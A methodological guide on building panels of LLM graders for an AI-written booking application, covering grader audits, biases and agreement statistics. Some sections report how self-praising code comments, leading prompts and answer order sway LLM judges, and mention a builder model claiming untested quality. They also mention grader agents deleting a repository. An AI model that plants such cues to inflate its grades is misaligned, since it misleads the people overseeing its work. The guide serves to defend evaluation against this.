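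Chauhan and colleagues show how to audit a grader for such errors. Before accepting a task, experts run a known good solution through the same grading system, and it must score 100% in three runs. For the models' own builds, the audit separates timeouts from infrastructure failures and checks that the grader worked. Their employer, Mercor, sells AI companies training data and evaluations made by experts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that leading models still need both. Its claims about how hard the tasks are therefore call for some caution, but the audit is worth copying. The audit mainly detects graders that fail good work. A grader that passed everything would also give the good solution 100%, so the audit also needs a version with a planted defect.

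Graders can damage the application they are testing. In Zhang and colleagues' study of agent harnesses, one builder deleted a code repository to prepare for another test and lost a component that the task needed. Another left its test content on the live site. Both failed tasks that they had passed without the extra checking. On a panel, damage by one grader can also distort the next grader's marks. If model B fills every Monday slot while testing, model C may report that customers can't book on Mondays. Each grader should therefore get its own copy of the application, with the same starting data, reset between items that change the data. Shi and colleagues rebuilt a separate environment for each recorded attempt so that judges could work at the same time.

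Starting data also prevents unfair failures. To test cancellations, a grader needs an existing appointment. If it has to create one through a broken booking form, it may never reach the cancellation page, and the application then fails both tests because of one fault. Nukrai and colleagues avoided this by including the necessary data in the request to the builder.

Perhaps the most worrying failure is when a grader passes something it hardly tried. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and asked agents to find them without a checklist. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, reached nearly all the places where the defects were but still missed 27.4% of them. The weakest missed 93.7%. Some defects look fine on the screen where the user triggers them and show up only on another page. For example, a grader could cancel an appointment,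 see a confirmation and stop, without checking whether the slot had reappeared in the calendar.

*GUITestScape* (2026) splits this problem into three questions: whether the agent reached the faulty feature, whether it triggered the fault, and whether it detected the fault. With an evidence log, the same questions can be asked when a grader reports a pass. If the log for the double-booking item shows only one customer making a booking, the grader never tried to trigger the fault, and the verdict should be "not tested".

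Graders may also appear to disagree because they tested different things. Model B might have Ben try the slot after Ana has booked it, and pass the application. Model C might send both requests at once and find two bookings. Both reports can be accurate, but the item should fail. Chauhan and colleagues saw a similar split between server tests and a browser grader. GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, a sales and customer database, passed about 85% of the server tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach many working functions through the interface.

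Vibe Code Bench avoids much of this by fixing the steps in advance. Fixed steps make disagreements easier to interpret but leave the same kind of gap as a written rubric. A reasonable compromise is to give each grader the same required steps and then let it explore, logging the two parts separately. Even with the same steps, graders may require different evidence, so the rubric item should specify what is acceptable. In one *EVIDENT* case, a person and GPT accepted an answer based on search results, while Qwen and Gemini required the city's own alerts page.

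### Which items are worth running

Running every item with every grader is expensive. Tran and colleagues paid $1.48 per workflow with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each of the 100 booking requirements took one workflow, three graders at that price would cost $444. GPT-5.2 cost $0.09 per workflow but agreed with people on only 36% of steps. Prices change quickly, and the time spent resetting the application and reading logs adds to the cost.

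Running the application is most useful for checking requirements that no test settles and that depend on several parts working together, on what the customer sees, or on the order of events. It is also useful when the graders that only read the code disagree about what it will do, or when they all pass an item but can't point to the code that enforces it. Mandatory items come first. Questions about code structure or documentation can stay with the graders that only read the code. If 25 items remain, having three graders run the application to check them would cost about $111.

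A cheaper option is to have one agent run the application and let all three graders judge a recording of the session, much as WebCraftBench does with a single grader. This works well for items like the wording of an error message, but poorly for double bookings, because if the agent never sent two requests at once, none of the graders will have the evidence they need.

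## Choosing the graders and hiding irrelevant cues

A grader's verdict should depend only on the application and the rubric item. In experiments, graders also respond to comments that praise the code, to hints in the prompt, and to which of two programs they read first. The developer can remove or balance most of these cues before grading starts.

### Which models to put on the panel

The three graders should come from different model families, because related models are more likely to share blind spots. Three sizes of one provider's model would probably make a weaker panel than three equally capable models from three providers. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

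Each model also has to be good at grading, which neither size nor special training guarantees. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models to pick the one correct answer in each of 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 80%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, scored 66%. A model almost nine times its size, which Meta had trained specifically to judge, scored 56%. All these models are over a year old and the scores are out of date, but it is still better to test a candidate than to choose it for its size or special training.

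The test should use code from the builder in question. Jiang and colleagues found that how judges ranked against each other depended on which model had written the code. One judge, QwQ, did much better on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on those by two Gemini models. A grader with a good record on model B's code may therefore do worse on model A's.

A trial run will also show whether a candidate returns usable verdicts. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, to choose between pairs of answers, and it gave a choice in the required format only 44% of the time. In many other cases it kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the programming problem itself. Their accuracy figures cover only the pairs it answered, so they may overstate how well it grades.

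The developer should record each model's exact version and finish the grading within days if possible. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) ran experiments for *Style, Not Self* in March and September 2026. By September, two of their Grok models were no longer available on the service, so they could not repeat the runs that used them.

### Separate conversations and separate verdicts

Each grader should start in a new conversation that contains only the instructions, the rubric item and the evidence. This matters most for model A. If it grades the application in the conversation where it built it, the record of its own work may make it more lenient, an effect known as self-attribution bias. In a long conversation, a mistake on one item can also affect the grading of the next, as in Zhuge and colleagues' study.

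Zhao and colleagues used a fresh session for every run but did not measure its effect. There is therefore little direct evidence that this precaution helps in code grading, but it requires little more than sending the code again.

Graders shouldn't see one another's verdicts either. If model C reads model B's mark first, their agreement may only mean that C followed B, and a majority vote loses much of its value. Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that outside opinions affect judges. They told judges that 90% of developers in an earlier pilot had preferred the style of the first program, which was also the correct one. Their GPT judge moved away from the majority opinion, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 74% when choosing a correct program and from 77% to 63% when choosing a correct unit test. Another model's verdict might have a different effect from a remark about style,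 so it is hard to predict which way model C would move. If the developer wants the graders to discuss an item, the graders should record their own verdicts first.

### Comments and names that change the grade

Builders often describe their own work. Model A might put "production-ready" in the booking application's documentation, or add a comment that the slot check "handles all edge cases correctly". Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how much such remarks affect LLM judges' verdicts. For each of five programming languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level competition problems, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the existing comments and asked the judges whether each program was correct. Then they asked again after making one of six changes that didn't affect what the program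 did.

These are GPT-4o's results on the Python programs:

| Change to the program | Correct programs passed | Incorrect programs failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
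| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The "correct code" comment made GPT-4o more likely to pass both correct and incorrect programs. Its average accuracy over the two columns fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, but the share of incorrect programs it passed rose from 37% to 49%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss most of this effect.

Across all the judges and languages, comments that misdescribed the task changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points. The average change was 5.6 points for crediting the code to a beginner, 4.3 for random variable names and 3.1 for an unused function. The "correct code" comment changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by an average of 24.7 points. The effect of one unused function had no consistent direction, but the effect of several did. Adding eight reduced the share of incorrect Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected from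 64% to 47%.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This roughly halved the average shift on incorrect programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 points. But Gemini's accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, so the change isn't an obvious improvement.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be harder to sway. But Zhao and colleagues found similar problems in 2026 using the pairs from CodeJudgeBench. They tested twelve cues: the order of the two answers and eleven kinds of note that described the two answers differently. For example, one note called the first answer a "refined revision" and the second the original draft.

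The largest shifts came from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a very small model trained for code. One note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive, and the second's as hesitant. On the code generation task, the note changed the judge's accuracy as follows:

| Correct program | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 93% |
| Second | 44% | 8% |

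The average with the note is about 50% because the judge chose the first program almost every time. The judge was barely better than chance even without the note, so the note had little judgment to override.

The GPT judge was much stronger, but notes still affected it. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy on code generation from 80% to 89%. This need not mean it judged better, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the favourable note on the correct answer. A note that the first answer had rich formatting and "engaging trivia" cut its accuracy on unit tests from 77% to 61%.

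Names had less predictable effects. Crediting the correct answer to a "well-known model" raised GPT's accuracy on code generation by about 3 points but lowered it on unit tests by 15. Telling GPT that its own model family had written the correct answer changed its accuracy by less than 3 points on every task. Nobody can reliably predict a name's effect and correct for it, so the developer should remove the name.

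For the booking application, this means checking the documentation, comments, author fields in the version history and any settings files named after model A's coding tool. The developer should also remove claims that the code is tested, secure or complete. If model A says it tested double bookings, the panel should rely on the test and its result rather than the claim.

### Identical and neutral instructions

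All three graders should receive the same instructions, word for word. Otherwise, a disagreement between B and C may come from differences in wording. When Barkhordar and Thapa paraphrased a prompt that asked models to pick out their own code, some accuracies changed by as much as ten points.

The instructions should also avoid suggesting an answer. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, tested this with 250 pairs of files from real projects. Each pair had one file with a known security vulnerability and one with the fix. After excluding three damaged files, they showed each remaining file to four models using five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two suggested, weakly or strongly, that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested that it had none.

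The strong bug-free prompt cut the share of vulnerable files that the models flagged by 16 to 93 percentage points. This overstates the loss, because a model can flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore checked by hand whether each model had found the actual vulnerability:

| Model | Flagged, neutral prompt | Flagged, bug-free prompt | Actual flaw found, neutral prompt | Actual flaw found, bug-free prompt |
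|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 36.8% |

With the neutral prompt, the models also flagged 68% to 97% of the fixed files, so most of them flagged nearly everything. The bug-free prompt suppressed many of these poor warnings along with some good ones. DeepSeek and Gemini lost less than 4 percentage points of correct detections, while GPT-4o-mini lost 28 and found almost nothing. These are small or older models, and a current grader might be less affected by the suggestion.

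The opposite hint had a smaller effect. Strongly suggesting a vulnerability increased the share of fixed files flagged as vulnerable by 1 to 14 percentage points. Three of the four models already flagged more than 90% of these files, so there was little room for a larger increase.

Giving all the graders the same wording therefore isn't enough. If the developer tells all three that the booking application has passed a security review, they may all let the same fault through, and their agreement will look reassuring. The developer should ask only whether the evidence shows that the requirement is met, and should present "no" as an ordinary answer.

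### Both orders when comparing two programs

If the hairdresser later gets a second version of the application and wants to know which is better, a grader may favour one because of the order in which it reads them. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers could change a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

The direction of position bias differs between models. On code generation, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was right 68% of the time when the correct program came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the correct program came first (61%) than when it came second (44%), so no single correction would suit both models.

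Fine-tuning a model as a judge may not remove position bias. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compares overall accuracy with a measure that takes position into account. The gap was 8% to 24% for general models from outside providers and 10% to 45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models had no gap because they give each answer its own numerical score, regardless of order.

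The usual remedy is to ask each grader twice, swapping the order of the programs the second time. A program wins only if the grader prefers it both times, and a split result counts as a tie. A grader that always picks the first program will then produce only ties, which is appropriate because its choices give no information about which program is better. This method doubles the number of gradings.

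Scoring the two versions separately also avoids the order problem, but it can fail to show which version is better. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score programs from 1 to 5, about half the pairs tied, even though one program in each pair was wrong. The order problem doesn't arise with the yes-or-no rubric, because it applies to a single booking application.

### Running the same grader again

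A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each word with some randomness. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by giving judges the same pairs twice, with the same prompt and settings but a new session each time. The table shows how often each judge repeated its choice:

| Judge | Which program is correct? | Which repair is correct? | Which unit test is correct? |
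|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

Random verdicts would give 50%, so a single run of the smallest judge on unit tests is useless. Verdicts were usually less stable on harder items. GPT, for example, repeated its choice on 88% of easy unit-test pairs but only 62% of hard ones.

Graders can be much more consistent than this, as Opus 4.5 was on the SWE Atlas rubric items. Barkhordar and Thapa set randomness to zero for models that allowed it. When they repeated one run six months later, they got the same answer on 97.5% of the items shown in the same order. Graders are probably more consistent on clear yes-or-no items than on close comparisons, though these studies used different models as well as different tasks.

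A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. The note about formatting and trivia that made GPT less accurate on unit tests also raised its repeat rate from 70% to 82%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the irrelevant note when the pair was hard to tell apart, which made its choices more consistent but less accurate.

Repeating one model therefore measures its stability but doesn't provide a second opinion. Suppose model B sometimes overlooks a file, and so wrongly fails a sound item in 10% of its runs. If the runs vary independently, the earlier arithmetic for three independent graders applies: the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and repetition has helped. Now suppose model B misunderstands how the database prevents double bookings, and wrongly fails that item in 90% of its runs. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

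$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972$$

Running model B repeatedly has made this mistake more certain. A grader that applies the database rule properly could correct it, but more runs of model B almost never will.

If three graders each mark an item three times, the developer should combine each grader's marks into one verdict before comparing the graders. Otherwise, a model that runs five times could outvote two others that run once each. The developer should also record when a grader's runs disagree, since two passes and one fail may mean that the item is vaguely worded or the evidence is incomplete.

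Grading three times instead of once would raise the cost of having three graders run the application for 25 items from the $111 estimated earlier to about $333. It makes sense to repeat the grading only for the mandatory items and a small sample of the rest at first, and to repeat more only if the verdicts change often between runs.

### What hiding the builder's name can't do

Removing a model's name from its code leaves its coding style in place. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could identify which model wrote a program with up to 97.56% accuracy. Removing comments lowered the accuracy of four other classifiers by only about 2 to 3 percentage points.

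However, graders are not trained to recognise authors and seem to be poor at it. Barkhordar and Thapa showed five models one program at a time and asked each model whether it had written the program. They scored each model by averaging its success rates on its own programs and on others' programs, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never said it had written a program, although a third of those it saw were its own.

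Some models seemed to do better when they had to pick their own program from a pair. GPT-5 picked correctly 82% of the time when the other program was by Grok 4 Fast. But always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5 seems to have relied on the documentation that made its programs longer. When the researchers removed comments, built-in descriptions and type annotations, and gave local variables neutral names, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45%, while a trained classifier still identified GPT-5's programs 94% of the time. The study found one clear case of a model preferring its own programs, Claude Haiku 4.5, and that preference also disappeared after these changes.

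This is mildly encouraging for blinding. But most of the models were small or fast versions, and their programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A whole booking application contains many more clues, and a stronger grader may be better at using them.

Small leaks can also reveal a program's author. An early version of the study's prompt for identifying authors listed the two names in the same order as the programs, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from the order alone. In another test, one builder had left a stray formatting marker in some of its programs. GPT-5 identified the author correctly in 72% of those cases and in 50% of the others.

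A grader may also misidentify which model wrote a program. When Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that two programs were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it picked out Opus's program only 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the documented program to Opus. Documentation would have been a good clue for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documented 98% of its programs, but Opus had documented only 7 of 257. A grader that favours programs whose style it attributes to a particular model may therefore favour the wrong model.

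Removing more material, such as comments, can also remove information a grader needs. Jiang and colleagues report that judges did significantly worse without comments, though their average fell only about one point, from 70.3% to 69.3%. One judge lost three points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained one. These were competition problems, where the task description contains nearly everything a judge needs. In the booking application, a comment might explain that a slot stays blocked for 15 minutes so the hairdresser can clean up. Without it, a grader might report the blocked slot as a bug.

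Similarly, Mitropoulos and colleagues note that messages attached to code changes convey the developer's intent and help reviewers interpret changes that the code alone may not explain. Graders can't score items about documentation if it is missing, and items about readable names make no sense once a program has renamed every variable.

A sensible compromise is to remove comments about who wrote the code and how good it is, but keep those that explain what it is meant to do. Graders should check these explanations against the requirements and the code, since a wrong comment can mislead them. If it is doubtful whether the code meets a mandatory item, the developer can have the same grader judge the code with and without comments, and read the code personally if the verdicts differ.

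Any automatic cleaning needs testing too. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's cleaning program broke some of the code by mishandling imports inside functions, and they had to repeat the affected judgments. Their final version left every model's test results unchanged.

### A checklist for the booking application

1. Choose models A, B and C from three providers. Try each on a few items with known answers, using model A's code, and record the exact versions.
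2. Make a grading copy of the application without model A's name or any praise of the code. Keep comments that explain its behaviour, and rerun the tests on the copy.
3. Write one neutral prompt and use it unchanged for all three graders.
4. Read a complete prompt, including the code and file names, and look for anything that still identifies the builder.
5. Start a new conversation for each grader and each item, with no record of the build and no marks from other graders.
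6. Run each grader three times on the mandatory items. Record one verdict per grader and note any split runs.
7. If there are two versions to compare, show them in both orders and count a win only when the grader chooses the same version twice.

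## Measuring how far the graders agree

Once models A, B and C have marked the booking application, the developer can compare their columns of marks two at a time. Suppose A and B produce these counts over the 100 requirements:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 10 |
| A fails | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same mark. Here it is (80 + 5) / 100, or 0.85. It is easy to understand and belongs in every report, but it depends heavily on how many items pass. A passes 90 items and B passes 85, so even if each had assigned that many passes at random, the two would still have agreed on most items.

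### Cohen's kappa for two graders

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It suits two graders who sort the same items into categories such as pass and fail. The first step is to work out how often the graders would agree if their marks were unrelated. With pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the expected agreement is

$$p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B) = 0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.15 = 0.78$$

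Kappa then compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} = 0.32$$

A and B achieved 7 of the 22 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa falls below 0 when graders agree less often than they would by chance. If both graders pass everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Jarmak points out that kappa is then undefined, not perfect.

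Suppose the application is much worse. A and B agree on passing 45 items and failing 40, while A alone passes 10 and B alone passes 5. Raw agreement is still 0.85, but the pass rates are now 55% and 50%, so expected agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.70.

The reason is that the 15 disagreements make up a much larger share of the failed items in the first case than in the second. In the first case, 20 items were failed by at least one grader and 5 by both. In the second, 55 were failed by at least one grader and 40 by both.

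Kappa depends on the application as well as the graders, so the graders did not necessarily do better work the second time. Suppose two graders each have an 8% chance of misgrading any item, independently of each other. They will agree on about 85% of the items in any application, but their kappa will be about 0.31 if 5% of the items are defective and about 0.71 if half are. Jarmak warns against comparing kappas from samples with different pass rates. The kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 between SWE Atlas's graders, for example, are not a target for the booking panel.

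### When nearly everything passes

Some statisticians regard a kappa of 0.32 with 85% agreement as a fault in the measure, and call it the kappa paradox. The usual alternative is AC1, devised by Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but subtracts a different quantity, calculated from the graders' average pass rate $\pi$:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the first set of marks, $\pi$ is 0.875, the quantity subtracted is about 0.22, and AC1 is 0.81.

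| | Most items pass | About half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, partly by whether each trial randomized individuals or whole communities. All three evaluators gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which the researchers found more plausible.

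Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 can be high when the raters' marks are unrelated. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and disagree as often as those rates allow, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 but a kappa of −0.11. A and B would get an AC1 of 0.72 if they marked the booking application independently at their usual pass rates, which makes their actual 0.81 much less impressive.

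A closer look at the trial data also supports using kappa. One evaluator put no trials in the "community" category, another put four there, and the third put six. The published counts imply that the last two had only one of those trials in common. The evaluators agreed about the common kind of trial but hardly at all about the rare kind. When the rare verdict is "this feature is broken", the hairdresser most needs to know how far the graders agree on that verdict.

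The same gap between kappa and AC1 appears in newer work on grading. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85 for the same answers to one question. Annotators answered yes to that question in only 11.8% of cases. If they had answered independently at that rate, AC1 would still have been about 0.74.

Kappa is the better default for a panel looking for faults, but it shouldn't appear alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside it, because a lopsided set of marks can lower kappa even when the judges usually agree. For the booking application, it would probably be most useful to add that A and B both failed 5 of the 20 items that at least one of them failed.

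### Three graders and missing marks

Suppose C passes 84 items. All three graders agree on 80 items and split two to one on the other 20. Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to several graders who have all marked every item:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of grader pairs that agree on an item. Three graders make three pairs, so a unanimous item counts as 1 and a split item as 1/3, which gives $\bar{P} = 0.867$. The overall pass rate $p$ is 259 out of 300, or 0.863, so $P_e$ is 0.764. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.43.

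A single figure for the panel can hide an odd one out, so the developer should also calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair:

| Pair | Items on which they agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85 | 0.32 |
| A and C | 86 | 0.39 |
| B and C | 89 | 0.58 |

B and C agree with each other more than either agrees with A. Since A built the application, the items that A passed and the other two failed are worth reading first.

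Fleiss' kappa needs a full table. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't, and it also works for ranks and numerical scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends it for LLM graders for this flexibility. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the marks among the items. For pass and fail marks, $D_o$ is the share of grader pairs that disagree, here 0.133. Shuffling 259 passes and 41 fails gives a $D_e$ of 0.237, so alpha is 0.437, compared with 0.435 for Fleiss' kappa. With complete pass-or-fail marks, it hardly matters which one the developer uses.

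The choice between Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha matters a good deal when some ratings are missing. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated ratings and deleted some at random. When half were missing, Fleiss' kappa was off by about 24% to 26%, because it drops every item that is missing any rating. Alpha keeps any item with at least two ratings and stayed within 1% of the true value.

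Graders do not skip items at random, though. If a browser agent times out mainly on the complicated features, alpha will measure agreement on the easy ones, so the report should include the number of items each grader left unmarked. Some "not tested" marks are also verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models diagnosing students' mistakes in maths tutoring, kept "not applicable" as an ordinary category because recognising that the evidence is insufficient is itself a judgment. By the same reasoning, a timeout counts as a missing mark, but "the evidence can't settle this item" counts as a third category alongside pass and fail.

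### Numerical scores

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally, so on a five-point scale, a mismatch of 4 and 5 counts as much as one of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, in proportion either to the gap or to its square.

For numerical scores, many studies report a correlation instead. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two graders place $n$ items. If no items tie and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$,

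$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one grader scores four applications 6, 7, 8 and 9, and another scores them 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both rank the applications in the same order, so every $d_i$ is zero and the rank correlation is 1. But if the pass mark is 7, the first grader passes three applications and the second passes one. Rank correlation is the right measure when the goal is only to pick the best application, but it doesn't measure differences in strictness, which affect how many applications pass.

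The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can include those differences. The version called ICC(2,1) estimates how far a single grader's score can stand in for another's, treating the graders as a sample from a larger pool. For $n$ items and $k$ graders,

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

The three terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance. $MS_R$ measures the variation between items, $MS_C$ the variation between graders' average scores, and $MS_E$ whatever is left. In the example, they are 3.33, 8 and 0:

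$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{3.33}{3.33 + \frac{2}{4} \times 8} = 0.45$$

The two-point difference in strictness has cut the result from 1 to 0.45. With two graders and many items, the formula comes close to

$$\frac{2c}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + d^2}$$

where $c$ is the covariance of their scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations, and $d$ is the difference between their averages. The last term is the penalty for strictness.

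Statistical software offers several versions of the ICC, which can give different results. A "consistency" version ignores differences in graders' strictness and would give 1 here. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) states which version it uses: two-way random effects, absolute agreement, single measures. Another version measures the reliability of the average of several graders, which is normally higher than that of any one grader. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.57, but the ICC for the annotators' average was 0.80.

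### Eighteen models and 6,081 student answers

All these differences appear in the largest comparison of model graders on code considered here. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI grade 6,081 answers from four years of tests in an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. Each model had to first solve the task itself, compare the student's solution with its own, and then choose "correct" (1 point), "almost correct" (0.5) or "incorrect" (0). Jukiewicz instructed the models in the prompt not to deduct points for not knowing topics the course had not yet reached.

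The models differed widely in strictness. Their mean grades ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.61 for Claude Haiku 3.5, while the teachers' mean was 0.73. The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers, whereas GPT-4.1 nano gave 69% of them a zero.

The models agreed much more on how to rank the software than on which grades to give it. Spearman correlations between pairs of models were about 0.55 to 0.89, while Cohen's kappa ranged from about 0.20 to 0.74. Claude Haiku 3.5's grades correlated moderately with those of the other models, but its kappa with them rarely exceeded 0.30.

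Models from the same provider tended to cluster together. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa, 0.74, and the analysis found separate groups for GPT-5, GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models. A sixth group held two outliers, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 3.5, the strictest and the most lenient graders. The clustering used rank correlation, so it shows that related models rank the answers similarly but reveals little about how strict they are. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same mean grade, although they come from three different providers. Some of Jukiewicz's descriptions of the groups are also unreliable. The paper describes the GPT-5 group as giving very few zeros, but its counts show that GPT-5 gave zero to 48% of the answers.

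Jukiewicz then used ICC(2,1) to compare each model's grades with the teachers' grades and with the grade that most of the 18 models gave.

| Model | Mean grade | ICC with the models' majority | ICC with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

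Twelve of the 18 models scored above 0.8 against the majority, though these scores were slightly raised because each model's own grade counted towards the majority. None scored above 0.47 against the teachers.

Jukiewicz offers two readings of this gap. Teachers may have been tired, inattentive or too kind, in which case the 18 models together could be the more consistent standard. Or the models may share blind spots and agree only because they make the same mistakes. Teachers may also have rewarded partial understanding that the models could not detect or did not give credit for.

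Strictness explains part of the gap. Claude Haiku 3.5 appears to match the teachers best partly because it was the most lenient model, which put its average grade closest to theirs. Removing the difference in averages from the two-grader formula raises Haiku's ICC from 0.47 to about 0.49 and GPT-5's from 0.38 to about 0.49, so Haiku's lead over GPT-5 came almost entirely from its leniency. After this correction, both models still disagreed a lot with the teachers about which answers deserved credit, and grades alone can't show who was right. Running the students' programs would have settled many cases.

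The models were the latest available in August 2025, so these figures don't describe current graders. The answers they graded were beginners' solutions to short exercises, and some barely worked. A panel grading a whole application by a strong model would find far fewer obvious errors. The 0.47 is also hard to judge without a figure for how well two teachers agree with each other.

### Nine judgments from three models

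*SLR-Eval* (2026) makes that comparison with newer graders. It is a benchmark for software specifications rather than code. An AI agent reads an early design proposal for a project such as Linux or Kubernetes, lists its flaws and suggests changes. Graders then check the agent's list against criteria drawn from experts' review of the proposal.

Each criterion receives nine judgments from only three models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each run three times. Across 39,698 criterion checks, the nine judgments were unanimous 86% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836.

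Three runs from each of three models give nine judgments, which make 36 pairs. Nine of those pairs compare a model with itself, which could inflate the average agreement of 94%, though not by much. Even if each model had always repeated its own verdict, different models would still have agreed about 92% of the time. On a smaller sample, the researchers took the majority verdict from each model's three runs and compared the models directly, which gave kappas of 0.76 to 0.82. Those kappas are a better guide to agreement on a panel with one vote per model.

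Two people independently marked that sample of 852 checks without seeing the models' verdicts:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| One model judgment and one reviewer, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine and reviewer 1 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of nine and reviewer 2 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine and both reviewers, where they agreed | 95.8% | 0.89 |

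A model agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. This result is much better than Jukiewicz's, but the task was narrower, since the graders only had to decide whether a written list covered a written point. The last row looks best partly because it leaves out the 89 checks the reviewers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

The panel was also consistently stricter than the reviewers, which the kappas don't show. It credited 22.4% of the criteria, while the reviewers credited 27.7% and 32.3%. In 86 of its 88 disagreements with reviewer 2, the panel withheld credit that the reviewer gave. Human graders would therefore have given agents higher absolute scores, even if the ranking of agents had stayed much the same.

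### Confidence intervals before labels

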